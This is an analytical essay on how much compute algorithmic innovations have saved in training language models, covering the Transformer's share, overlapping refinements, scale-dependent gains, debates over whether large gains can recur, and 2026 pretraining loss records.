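The shares come from logarithms because the gains multiply. The Transformer divides the compute needed by 352 whenever it is introduced, but its share of the total compute saved depends on the order of the innovations. Suppose training a model takes 1 unit of compute with the newest methods, and therefore about 3,390 with the oldest (the product of the rounded gains). If the Transformer comes first, it reduces compute from 3,390 units to 9.6, which is 99.7% of the total saving. If it comes last, it reduces compute from 352 units to 1, which is only 10%, and the small refinements, which now come first, account for 62%.

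Counting halvings removes this problem because dividing by 352 is 8.5 halvings whenever it happens. An innovation's log share is its number of halvings divided by the total number. The Transformer's log share is 72%. Without it, developers would still have kept a factor of 9.6, which is different from keeping 28% of the saving.

The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gave 6,930-fold for the same period, compared with 3,360-fold in the current version. Almost all of the difference comes from the Transformer and rebalancing, whose combined gain fell from about 2,700-fold to 1,300-fold. Later posts still quote the older figures. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the paper, attributed 91% of the gains at a 2025 budget to these two innovations, and in August 2026 Forethought quoted a total of 21,400-fold for that budget. The 21,400 covers the period to 2025 and is for about 15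 times as much compute, so its closeness to the 22,000 doesn't mean that the two estimates agree. The current total works out to about 2.1-fold a year over eleven years, compared with 2.23-fold in the first version, which is the rate Epoch AI quotes.

### Gains that overlap

The refinements to the Transformer contribute so little because their gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues tested changes to normalization, position encoding, the activation function and the learning-rate schedule one at a time, and those gains multiply to 3.55-fold. When they reverted all four changes together, the difference was only 1.33-fold.

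They found a similar mismatch over the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer. At a loss of 5.3, multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold advantage, but the fitted lines show a 7.9-fold advantage. Replacing the LSTM with the 2017-style Transformer gives about a 6-fold gain in both calculations, so nearly all of the mismatch comes from the four refinements.

The researchers explain this by comparing the Transformer to a car. A Model T engine might run much worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Removing one modern component from a modern Transformer may cause a similar mismatch, which makes the component look more valuable than it was when developers first adopted it. A component's value can also depend on the type of network. Adam saves compute in Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers, either plain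 SGD or RMSProp.

The size of the overlap is uncertain because the combined gain of 1.33 comes from lines fitted to whole families of models, while the separate gains come from ablations on a single small model. When the researchers used individual training curves for the combined gain, as they had for the separate gains, they got 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55. The gains still overlap, but perhaps only by a factor of 1.3. Using 2.7 instead of 1.33 in the table would double the total to about 6,800.

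Gundlach and colleagues divide the combined gain among the four refinements in proportion to the logarithm of the gain each gave when tested alone. Rotary position encoding, which gave a 1.44-fold gain alone, then contributes about 1.09-fold. The four contributions multiply to the combined gain, but this method assumes that every refinement overlaps with the others to the same degree. Only experiments that revert the changes in pairs and threes could test that assumption.

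### The order of the steps

Using logarithms makes the order of the innovations irrelevant only if each gain is the same wherever it comes in the sequence. The Transformer's gain depends on its position, because the 352-fold figure is what remains after the 3.7-fold penalty from the Kaplan rule. If developers had balanced model size and training data correctly from the beginning, the Transformer's log share would be 88% and rebalancing would have no share.

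For the same reason, a different estimate of the Kaplan rule's waste moves credit between the Transformer and rebalancing without changing the total. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the waste at the 2023 budget is 2.4-fold instead of 3.7-fold. The Transformer's gain then rises to about 540-fold and its log share to 77%, while the log share for rebalancing falls to 11%.

If the LSTM were as badly balanced as the Transformer, it would also have a 3.7-fold penalty, and the total would be about 12,400. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the penalty for historical LSTMs. But developers had no rule for balancing LSTMs, and they often trained them on small datasets. The ratio of parameters to training data varies by more than five orders of magnitude among the models that Ho and colleagues studied, so many of those models must have been far from the best balance.

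The total also depends on the level of performance at which methods are compared. The 3,360-fold figure is measured at the loss of a model trained with 2023 methods and a 2023 budget. If the target is instead the loss of an LSTM trained with that budget, a well-balanced 2017-style Transformer would need about 1/230 of the compute, or 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP. The Kaplan rule wastes little compute at such a small budget, so rebalancing contributes 1.15-fold instead of 3.7-fold. With the later refinements and mixture-of-experts included, the total is about 600-fold, and the log share for rebalancing drops from 16% to 2%.

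Both totals are valid, but the larger one, 3,360, is the better comparison for the 22,000 from Ho and colleagues. They estimate that, without better methods, the same improvement would have taken 22,000 times more compute. The 3,360 likewise measures how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one.

### The missing factor of 6.5

The identified contributions multiply to a factor of 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 of the total 22,000 unexplained. On a logarithmic scale, the identified contributions make up 81% of the total, including 59% from the Transformer, and the unexplained factor makes up the other 19%.

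A larger gain from mixture-of-experts could fill most of the gap. Using the 7-fold estimate for recent designs instead of the assumed 2-fold raises the total to about 11,800 and leaves a gap of less than 2-fold. The log share of mixture-of-experts would then be 21%, more than that of rebalancing. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a post about the paper, supports a figure above 2, arguing that many studies understate the gain because they do not compare models at equal compute with the right amount of training text for each kind of model.

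But a larger gain from mixtures of experts can explain the 22,000 only if the models behind that figure used them. Some could have, because Ho and colleagues list the kinds of models they excluded, such as those that look up text in a database or learn from a larger model, and mixtures are not on the list. However, the formula they fitted describes dense Transformers, and they mention mixture-of-experts as something that future models might use, with GPT-4 as a rumoured example. This suggests that mixtures had little influence on the result.

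Their method might also have missed the saving. It predicts loss from the number of parameters, and published counts for mixtures usually include every expert. A mixture with 100 billion parameters would therefore look like a dense model of that size with a higher loss than expected, although it needed far less compute to train. If the data contained few or no mixtures, mixture-of-experts should count as a gain of 1 in explaining the 22,000. The account then explains only about 1,700-fold, and the gap grows to 13-fold. Mixture-of-experts is therefore a poor explanation for this gap, even though it may have saved developers a great deal of compute.

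Other omissions are more plausible. All the models in the account use AdamW, including the LSTM, so the total excludes the 1.67-fold advantage over SGD that Gundlach and colleagues measured. The LSTM also benefits from a training recipe published in 2017 and a cosine learning-rate schedule. The total therefore omits any gains from better ways of training recurrent networks developed between 2012 and 2017. It also omits any gain from the invention of the LSTM.

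Gundlach and colleagues also left out tokenizers because they considered the evidence too uncertain. They cite a 2024 study by Ali and colleagues in which an inefficient tokenizer raised the cost of training by 68%. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a reason to discount that figure, which appears to come from using a tokenizer built for English on text in many languages, a mistake that few developers would make.

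Changes in tokenization could also have affected the 22,000 figure without saving compute. Ho and colleagues cite a result in which splitting text into word fragments instead of whole words lowered an LSTM's perplexity by about 30%. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this single change could look like more than three years of progress. It probably did not distort the trend that much, because models tested on the same text collection mostly used similar vocabularies. When the researchers added a term for vocabulary size to their formula, the halving time was 8.0 months, almost the same as before.

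These omissions could easily fill the gap. Multiplying 1.67 for the optimizer, 1.68 for tokenizers and 3 for training data gives 8.4, which is more than the missing 6.5. The factor of 3 is the largest difference in training efficiency among most common web datasets, in a comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite. The true product is probably smaller, given how much the gains from the refinements overlapped. With so many adjustable factors, finding a combination that reaches 22,000 would be weak evidence that the combination is right.

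*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises the opposite puzzle, because it describes the account as matching the trend estimate perfectly even though the account omits innovations that should have contributed, especially those that made long contexts practical. The post concludes that some of the included gains must be slightly wrong. The puzzle is less serious now that the total is 3,360, because the omitted innovations could help explain the 6.5-fold gap between that total and the trend estimate.

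Uncertainty in the halving time may explain the whole gap. A halving time of 10.3 months, instead of the central estimate of 8.4, would lower the total saving from 22,000-fold to 3,360-fold, and 10.3 months is well inside the original 95% interval. In the published conference version of the study, Ho and colleagues give an even wider 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. At 22 months, the total saving would be only about 45-fold. The 6.5-fold gap is small compared with this uncertainty, so it is weak evidence that an important innovation is missing.

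### How far the total could move

The reconstructed total is also very uncertain, because most of it comes from the difference between two fitted exponents, the LSTM's and the modern Transformer's. Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of making that difference 25% larger or smaller. If only the LSTM's exponent changed, it would move from 0.067 to about 0.060 or 0.074.

The effect of changing the slope depends on which point of the line stays fixed. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when the researchers fixed the line at the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they fixed the coefficient A instead.

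The second range overstates the uncertainty because it includes lines that the experiments already rule out. Keeping A fixed makes the line pivot at a budget of one FLOP, 16 orders of magnitude below the experiments. At 10^16 FLOP, the LSTM's fitted reducible loss is 3.36, but the altered lines give about 2.6 and 4.3. A line that pivots at 10^16 FLOP at least agrees with the measurements there.

The narrower range still covers a factor of 74 and includes 22,000. Lowering the LSTM's exponent by about 8% would close the whole gap. The 95% interval for that exponent is only ±0.001, which by the same calculation would put the total between roughly 2,500 and 4,600. But this interval covers only the scatter of the points around the line. The researchers expect larger errors from the training settings, the choice of dataset and the assumed irreducible loss. When they refitted the lines with irreducible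 losses from 1.6 to 2.2, the total changed much less than it did when the slopes were varied.

The ranking of the innovations is much more stable than the total. In the current account, the Transformer and rebalancing have a combined log share of 88%. If the later refinements and mixture-of-experts stay at 2.6-fold, that share is 91% for a total of 35,860-fold, 84% for 485-fold, and about 65% for only 17-fold. However, these tests change the slope by a limited amount and do not cover the possibility that the lines bend outside the measured range. If a bend kept the Transformer's gain at about 13-fold, the later refinements and mixture-of-experts would account for more than a quarter of a much smaller total.

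### The choice of reference algorithm

Every gain so far has been measured against the LSTM. When gains depend on scale, choosing a different baseline can change both the size and the speed of the measured progress. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same methods every year but increasing compute. Training budgets for leading models have grown about 4.2-fold a year.

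Even with no new inventions, these models appear to become about 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, because the distance between the two fitted lines widens as budgets grow. The researchers assume that the models are always twice as efficient as a dense Transformer, so their efficiency relative to that baseline does not grow.

When the reference is a Transformer that follows the Kaplan rule, the gain from rebalancing grows by about 20% a year between budgets of 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP, but by about 70% a year between the 2023 budget and 10^24 FLOP. A graph of these gains over time would seem to show discoveries speeding up, although the better rule is the only discovery.

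The zero growth against dense Transformers also depends on the assumption that the gain from mixture-of-experts is the same at every scale. If the gain grows with compute, as in the formula from Tian and colleagues, the same unchanging models would seem to improve by about 15% a year.

A rate of progress therefore needs to state which method it is measured against. Comparing the Transformer with the LSTM shows how much compute it has saved since 2017, but finding out whether this year's methods are better than last year's requires comparing those two directly, ideally at the same compute budget. Measured savings over the LSTM could keep growing rapidly for years even if nobody improved on current methods.

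It is also unclear how meaningful a comparison across a whole decade is. An LSTM would need about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to match a model trained with 2023 methods and a 2023 budget, and nobody will train one. Trend studies calculate a total by multiplying yearly gains, which may apply to different kinds of models. If one innovation makes small models ten times cheaper to train, and a later one does the same for large models, the product is 100, but no model has become 100 times cheaper. An old improvement matters to someone training a large model today only if it still helps at that size and for the abilities that matter now.

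Ho and colleagues give a related warning about their own extrapolation. Some innovations, such as particular tokenizers or training settings, may become obsolete as models grow, and recent ones may do little for small models. They also say their work is not compelling evidence that modern methods would let a very small model match a much larger one.

This objection weakens the reconstructed account less than it weakens a chain of yearly rates. Developers of large models still use attention, balance model size against data and include most of the later refinements, so these gains can apply to the same model. But the account depends on an LSTM that nobody has trained at the relevant size.

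Comparing methods only a few years apart avoids much of this difficulty, because researchers have trained both at useful sizes. Ho and colleagues cite a comparison by Hernandez and Brown, in which a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 recurrent network at translating English into French with 61 times less compute. The fitted lines for language models give a similar gain, about 77-fold, at 2017 compute budgets. The translation result covers a different task and includes three years of other improvements, but it makes a large gain from the Transformer at that scale more believable. No comparable test exists at 2023 compute budgets.

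## Whether gains as large can happen again

Most of the savings that researchers can trace up to 2023 came from replacing the LSTM and from rebalancing model size against training data. Developers cannot repeat either change, so training may now get cheaper much more slowly unless other large improvements exist.

### Corrections, multipliers and better exponents

Correcting a mistake can save only the compute that the mistake wasted. GPT-3 probably took 1.6 to 3 times as much training compute as a well-balanced model with the same loss, so perfect balance could have cut its compute by no more than that factor.

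A constant multiplier, such as a better activation function, saves about the same proportion of compute at every budget. The saving is usually small, but researchers can keep finding more of these improvements. Thirteen that each cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 would together cut it more than tenfold, if their effects didn't overlap.

A better scaling exponent saves more compute as training budgets grow. Suppose a new design raises the exponent from 0.093, the value for modern Transformers in the small-scale experiments, to 0.100, and the two designs perform equally well at 10^18 FLOP. The old design would need 1.2 times as much compute to match the new one at 10^19 FLOP, 1.4 times as much at 10^20 and 4 times as much at 10^26. Below 10^18 FLOP, the new design does worse.

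Better exponents seem to be rare. The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer is the only change with much evidence of a better exponent, and that evidence comes from very small networks. Newer recurrent networks and hybrids had nearly the same exponents as Transformers. If Merrill and colleagues are right that the exponent depends on the text, no new network design will improve it.

The gain from mixture-of-experts seems to grow with compute, but much more slowly than the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, so the method doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

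### The argument that the largest gains are over

In February 2026 Steve Byrnes argued in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that learning algorithms have improved much less since 2018 than the usual estimates suggest. His argument has four steps:

1. The Transformer and the correction of the Kaplan rule produced most of the measured saving.
2. Both were one-time changes.
3. All other improvements to network designs, optimizers and settings since 2018 add up to less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year.
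4. Better use of the hardware cannot make up the difference, because it has a ceiling.

If this is right, an eight-month halving time is a poor guide to future gains. Halving every eight months from 2018 to 2026 would have produced a gain of about 4,100-fold, hundreds of times more than Byrnes's estimate.

Byrnes says he wrote the post quickly and has no experience training language models. He raised the figure in the third step from 3–5-fold to 10-fold after readers commented on an earlier version. His estimate excludes better data, longer contexts and reinforcement learning, all of which he considers important.

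Byrnes does not rule out large gains, since he expects a different kind of AI to replace language models eventually. His argument is about the periods between such shifts. He thinks the history of language models supports, though only weakly, the view that researchers who settle on an approach soon get close to the best it can do with the available data and hardware. The alternative view is that thousands of person-years of small discoveries still lie ahead, which together would produce gains of orders of magnitude.

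### How well each step holds up

The first step agrees with the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the Transformer and rebalancing make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. But that reconstruction covers only loss, and only up to mid-2023. In a comment on Byrnes's post, a member of Gundlach's team described reinforcement learning, the Muon optimizer and methods for handling long contexts as important contributors outside the paper's scope. The concentration of gains before 2023 is therefore weak evidence about the years since.

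The second step is true of these two changes, but other mistakes may remain uncorrected. Byrnes suggests that researchers took until 2022 to correct the Kaplan rule because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and because exposing it required many expensive runs. Both reasons would also apply to a flaw in current recipes that matters only at budgets nobody has tried.

Adjusting the balance between model size and data is unlikely to bring another large gain, because a ratio that is off by a factor of four wastes only about 16% of the compute. Researchers have examined other settings less closely. In tests by Wen and colleagues, correcting a learning rate that several papers had copied from GPT-3 made AdamW nearly twice as efficient on a small model.

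The third step depends heavily on the gain from mixture-of-experts. Byrnes allows up to 3-fold for it, less than 1.5-fold for five changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and 2-fold for tricks they did not study. Together these multiply to 9-fold. Replacing the 3-fold figure with the 7-fold estimate for well-designed recent mixtures raises the product to 21-fold, or 46% a year over eight years.

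Experiments have produced figures both above and below Byrnes's estimate. Patel and Han found that model recipes improved 3.7-fold from 2019 to 2025, not counting mixture-of-experts. The NanoGPT speedrun achieved about 30-fold with fixed data, though partly through tuning for one small task. A commenter on Byrnes's post says the field has produced more than 40 innovations, lists 15 from recent Chinese models, and objects that the small-scale ablations covered only six. Many innovations therefore remain unmeasured, but their number is little evidence of how large the missing gains are. The commenter credits Muon alone with a 2-fold gain, for example, while the best-controlled tests found 1.1- to 1.4-fold. The total gain since 2018 could plausibly be a factor of a few tens instead of 10, which is still far below the trend estimate.

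The fourth step is the most secure. A training run that achieves 40% of its chips' peak speed can get at most 2.5 times faster on the same chips at the same numerical precision. According to figures the same commenter collected, large runs achieved 46% in 2022 (PaLM), 38–43% in 2024 (Llama 3.1) and 39% in 2025 (Llama 4). Engineers did a lot of work in those years, but much of it only offset the delays of larger clusters. Chip utilization doesn't change a run's FLOP count, but it matters for claims about cost.

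### Small gains every few months

Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year. In 2020, his team had estimated 1.68-fold a year. His account, which appears in Byrnes's post, describes frequent 1.2-fold gains and rare 10-fold ones. With 1.2-fold gains alone, a company would need about eight a year to reach 4-fold if their effects multiplied fully. If they overlapped as much as the refinements to the Transformer did, it would need between 10 and 34. A single 10-fold discovery would provide 20 months of progress at 4-fold a year.

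Byrnes doubts Amodei's figure of 4-fold gains a year. Over seven years, that rate would compound to about 16,000-fold, and he thinks even 3,000-fold would be far too much for changes made since the Transformer. Several readers replied that Amodei was describing the current rate and had suggested that it used to be lower. More researchers now work on the problem, so faster progress is possible, though the easiest improvements may already have been made.

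Byrnes suspects that some of the 4-fold gain comes from counting the same progress twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the larger cluster runs at 40% of peak speed instead of 60%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. The company might record this as a 1.5-fold improvement in its algorithms, although it has only kept its efficiency constant as its compute grew. Multiplying that 1.5 by the growth in compute would overstate the total.

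Amodei may also have meant to include better training data, as some readers assumed. He did not list the improvements, so nobody outside the company can check the rate. Private methods could make training much more efficient, since Mertens and colleagues found that developers differ in efficiency by up to 61-fold.

MIRI's estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025 would suggest that large gains have continued, but it may measure how quickly other developers catch up with a leading model, while the best available methods improve much more slowly. A reader of the analysis objects that the estimate depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could match them with less compute without any new discovery.

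### The gain from reasoning training

The best candidate for a recent large gain is reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning before answering problems with checkable answers, and training rewards successful attempts. Ho and Berg (2025) estimate that this improved models about as much as a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute would. That is larger than the 3.7-fold gain estimated for rebalancing at a 2023 budget, and it came after the period covered by the 22,000-fold figure.

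Loss does not measure this gain, and a single multiplier may not describe it well either. One commenter on Byrnes's post argues that reasoning training let models do advanced mathematics and long programming tasks that earlier models were far from being able to do. If the old method could not learn a task with any amount of compute, the compute-equivalent gain for that task is undefined.

In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The cause is difficult to isolate because several things changed within a few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning, and their models began to produce long chains of reasoning and use more compute on each answer. The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test allows only five attempts and no outside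 tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning could still be a one-time gain. A contributor to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* points out that developers at first used little compute for it compared with pretraining, so they could increase the amount very quickly. Once the two stages use about the same amount, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute. If the extra progress stopped then, it would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

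In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist reports that capability scores for OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024 and have continued at roughly that rate. The rate of improvement for Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that both companies may have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training at different times.

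A steeper slope that has lasted about two years does not look like a brief catch-up. But if two companies each sped up once for the same reason, the industry had one large innovation that spread, not two. The data for each company are also sparse, and the scores partly reflect larger budgets.

### Methods that need large budgets

The gain from reasoning training may also depend on scale. A model has to solve some problems before training can reward its successes, and Forethought cites work in which small models levelled off at much lower performance than large ones. But no experiment has measured how the gain changes with compute, and one would be hard to design because reinforcement learning follows several other training stages that would also vary.

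Forethought generalizes from cases like this, arguing that if many innovations work only at scale, each increase in training budgets reveals methods that nobody could have noticed before. Such methods also become easier to find, because a larger gain stands out even against a well-tuned baseline. If every innovation instead gave the same gain at every scale, a larger budget would not make any particular discovery easier.

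For example, a researcher testing the hypothetical design with an exponent of 0.100 at 10^19 FLOP would see a 1.2-fold gain, which a badly chosen learning rate could easily produce or hide. At 10^26 FLOP, the gain would be 4-fold. Similarly, Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026. By then, even a poor implementation would beat the LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss the improvement.

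DeepSeek-V3 gives some support to this view. Its developers had restricted access to advanced chips, and Josephson reports that its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek-V3 still achieved strong performance, with the help of lower-precision arithmetic, mixture-of-experts and a more compact form of attention. A developer can therefore make progress with limited compute. But the most effective of these methods work best at scale, and DeepSeek used little compute only by comparison with Meta, so the example doesn't show that a developer with a thousandth of the compute could have done the same.

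Gains can also shrink with scale. In one careful set of tests, Muon's advantage fell from 1.4-fold to 1.1-fold as models grew. Data filtering also became less useful with more compute. Nobody knows how many methods would help only at budgets larger than today's, or how much they would help. Forethought therefore treats scale-dependence as a reason to trust past rates of progress less, since future progress could be faster or slower. The next increase in budgets might reveal something as valuable as the Transformer, or very little.

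### The loss records of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have published new evidence about recent pretraining. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released the losses of 13 base models (models before reinforcement learning) in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) by Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, who wanted to give developers a shared measure for deciding when to slow down. On 4 December, Anthropic released its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, after whom the 2020 scaling rule is named. The losses fall over time at both companies.

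overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Most of the improvement after GPT-4 is recent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was barely better at pretraining than GPT-4, almost three years older, and that steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

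Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The lines meet in February 2026. After that, the loss fell by 0.156 a year instead of 0.022, or 7.1 times as fast.

Steady progress would have made the yearly drop in loss shrink, not grow. If compute and efficiency both grow at constant rates, the scaling law implies that the reducible loss falls by the same percentage each year, so each drop is smaller than the last. Unless something is wrong with the measurements, compute, methods or data must have improved faster in 2026.

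Mowshowitz mentions two concerns about the measurements. The first is that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration. The second is that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI began splitting text into tokens that tend to be longer, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the change would have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and made the later acceleration look too large.

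Even perfect measurements would not show how much the methods improved, because that calculation also needs the compute used for each model, the scaling exponent and the irreducible loss. OpenAI's record includes none of these. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown irreducible loss among the problems that Pachocki himself raised.

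The floor makes an enormous difference. Suppose that the exponent is 0.1. The table shows how many times GPT-4's compute its own methods would need to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76:

| Assumed irreducible loss | Compute needed with GPT-4's methods |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 times |
| 0.5 | 95 times |
| 0.6 | 745 times |

Some of this gain may have come from a larger training run. Assuming an irreducible loss of 0.5, better methods and data would account for a 9.5-fold gain if the newer model used 10 times as much compute as GPT-4, and for none of the gain if it used 95 times as much.

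Several explanations fit OpenAI's record, and one from the LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, requires no sudden burst of discovery. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept acquiring chips. Once it solved its problems, it applied two years of research at once in a model known internally as Spud, around March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. It then used the chips it had acquired for several larger runs.

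Gw supports this with public remarks by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described Spud as two years of research coming together. The timing also fits, because outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, and roughly five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Gw argues that METR should have treated this account as the default explanation, but does not claim that it is certainly true.

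The mechanism is plausible. Larsen and colleagues describe a similar one in their analysis of proposed limits on loss, where a company can catch up very quickly if its researchers have kept discovering methods it did not use. If that happened here, the right comparison is the average rate over the delay and the catch-up together. METR's lines imply an average fall of about 0.06 a year from two years before February 2026 to nine months after it. This is still almost three times the earlier rate, but far below the sevenfold increase.

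METR has also tried to explain why standard capability indices did not improve faster when the loss began falling faster. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested in a 5 December note that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Two models with the same loss could then differ in ability when both are free to reason at length. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it would not explain why the loss fell faster.

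The record is therefore evidence against the claim that pretraining has run out of improvements, but it shows no new gain as large as the Transformer's. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. If that happened, the rate at which human researchers found improvements after 2018 would no longer be a useful guide to future progress.

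### Progress with a fixed compute budget

AI systems that do research could keep improving training methods even if the supply of chips stopped growing. Some researchers think this could lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next without more hardware. Past efficiency gains are a poor guide to that possibility if they depended on growing budgets.

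Gundlach and colleagues suggest in *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* that growth in compute may have driven much of what looks like algorithmic progress. Forethought illustrates this with figures from the first version of their paper. The total gain over eight years is 21,400-fold if budgets grow as they actually did, but 155-fold if compute is fixed at 10^18 FLOP. These gains correspond to halving times of about 7 and 13 months, respectively.

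The slowdown is greater over a longer period. A 155-fold gain over eleven years is 1.58-fold a year, a halving time of 18 months. Most of that gain comes from a single change, the switch to the Transformer. Later refinements and mixture-of-experts, together worth 2.6-fold by current estimates, amount to about 17% a year between 2017 and 2023. A larger gain from mixture-of-experts would raise this rate, but only with a budget large enough to obtain it.

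Davidson accepts that scale-dependence makes an intelligence explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small. Many models of such an explosion depend on a number r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. Growing budgets can inflate r by making new methods look better than they would be at a constant budget.

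How much they inflate it depends on whether a company measures its yearly gain at the new, larger budget or at last year's. In Davidson's invented example, where the budget triples, the gain is 3.3-fold before rounding at the new budget and 2.5-fold at the old one. Growth rates are logarithms of these gains, so the growth rate at the old budget is about three quarters of the rate at the new one. An estimated r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, reversing the prediction.

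Davidson thinks the real distortion is smaller because companies probably compare their methods every few months, so compute grows much less between a discovery and its measurement. If companies make four comparisons a year and improvements arrive evenly, the numbers in his example imply that the excess falls from 33% to about 7%.

However, that 7% is relative to the budget at the start of each quarter, and those budgets are growing. Relative to a budget frozen for the whole year, the excess would still be about 20%. Frequent measurement removes much of the benefit that a method gets from growth after its discovery, but it does not show what the company would have gained without growth.

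The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Gundlach and colleagues compare every later method with an LSTM, so their total includes all the growth in the Transformer's advantage since 2017. A company that compares this year's Transformer with last year's does not count that growth, so its estimate can be nearly free of the distortion even if the 22,000-fold figure is heavily distorted.

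Neither comparison shows whether a company with a fixed budget would keep finding new methods as quickly. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson acknowledges that progress might be much slower if researchers lost access to algorithms that emerge only at new scales. He counts METR's statement that it foresees no bottlenecks as evidence against this. He also notes that additional research labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of compute, though one could still appear later.

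Davidson wants companies to reduce some of the uncertainty by publishing the data behind these calculations, including how their newest methods perform at an older budget. Measuring that would take an extra training run, which in his example would cost a third as much as the new model.

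## How much of the saving reaches developers with less compute

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so developers with little compute have gained much less from it than those with a lot. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at about 20-fold for 10^16 FLOP, compared with 3,360-fold at the 2023 compute budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. They conclude that new network designs may increase inequality between developers. They also note that Sherry and Thompson found a similar pattern in conventional algorithms in 2021.

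### The gain at a fixed small budget

Those two figures are not quite comparable, because the gain depends on whether the LSTM or the newer model has the stated budget. The table applies both conventions to the fitted lines for the LSTM and the 2017-style Transformer, then adds 2.6-fold for later refinements and mixture-of-experts:

| Training budget (FLOP) | Total gain if the LSTM has this budget | Total gain if the newer model has it |
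|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 19 times | 36 times |
| 10^18 | 58 times | 160 times |
| 10^20 | 180 times | 740 times |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 600 times | 3,600 times |

The 20-fold figure matches the first column, and the 3,360-fold figure is close to the second. With the same convention for both gains, the gain at the 2023 budget is about 30 or 100 times the gain at 10^16 FLOP, depending on the convention, not 170 times.

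The 155-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP, from the first version of the paper, also fits the second column. Forethought gets a doubling time of 13 months by assuming that this gain occurred between 2017 and 2025. With Gundlach's dates of 2012 to 2023, the doubling time is 18 months.

The end date doesn't change the total, because the budget is fixed and the account includes no innovations after 2023. About 80% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from the switch to the Transformer, so neither doubling time describes steady progress.

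At the smallest budgets, cheaper chips may have helped more than better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues compare the 20-fold gain they attribute to algorithms with the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years, but their total leaves out better training data. For the NanoGPT speedrun, Gundlach estimates that including better data and better use of it would raise the gain since GPT-2 from about 30-fold to 300-fold, or from 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold a year. He cautions that this estimate relies mostly on anecdotal information about GPT-2's training.

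All these budgets are small by current standards. The 2023 budget follows the trend for notable models in general, not the largest ones, and GPT-3 had already used 24 times as much compute in 2020. Gundlach gives a 2024 rental price of $3.44 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip. If the chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^18 FLOP costs about $2.40 and the whole 2023 budget about $31,000. A university group or a start-up can now afford a run large enough to get most of the gain that the paper attributes to large developers.

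### Matching a recent model

Hardly any developer today is choosing between an LSTM and a Transformer, so how quickly the cost of matching an existing model falls matters more in practice. GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so its training cost already reflected the saving from the switch. Only later improvements can make it cheaper to train a model of the same ability.

GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI released in 2025, used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scored much higher on MMLU. In Epoch AI's review of the evidence, Anson Ho used the relation between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models to convert the difference in scores into a compute saving of 2- to 5-fold a year, which compounds to between 32-fold and about 3,100-fold over five years.

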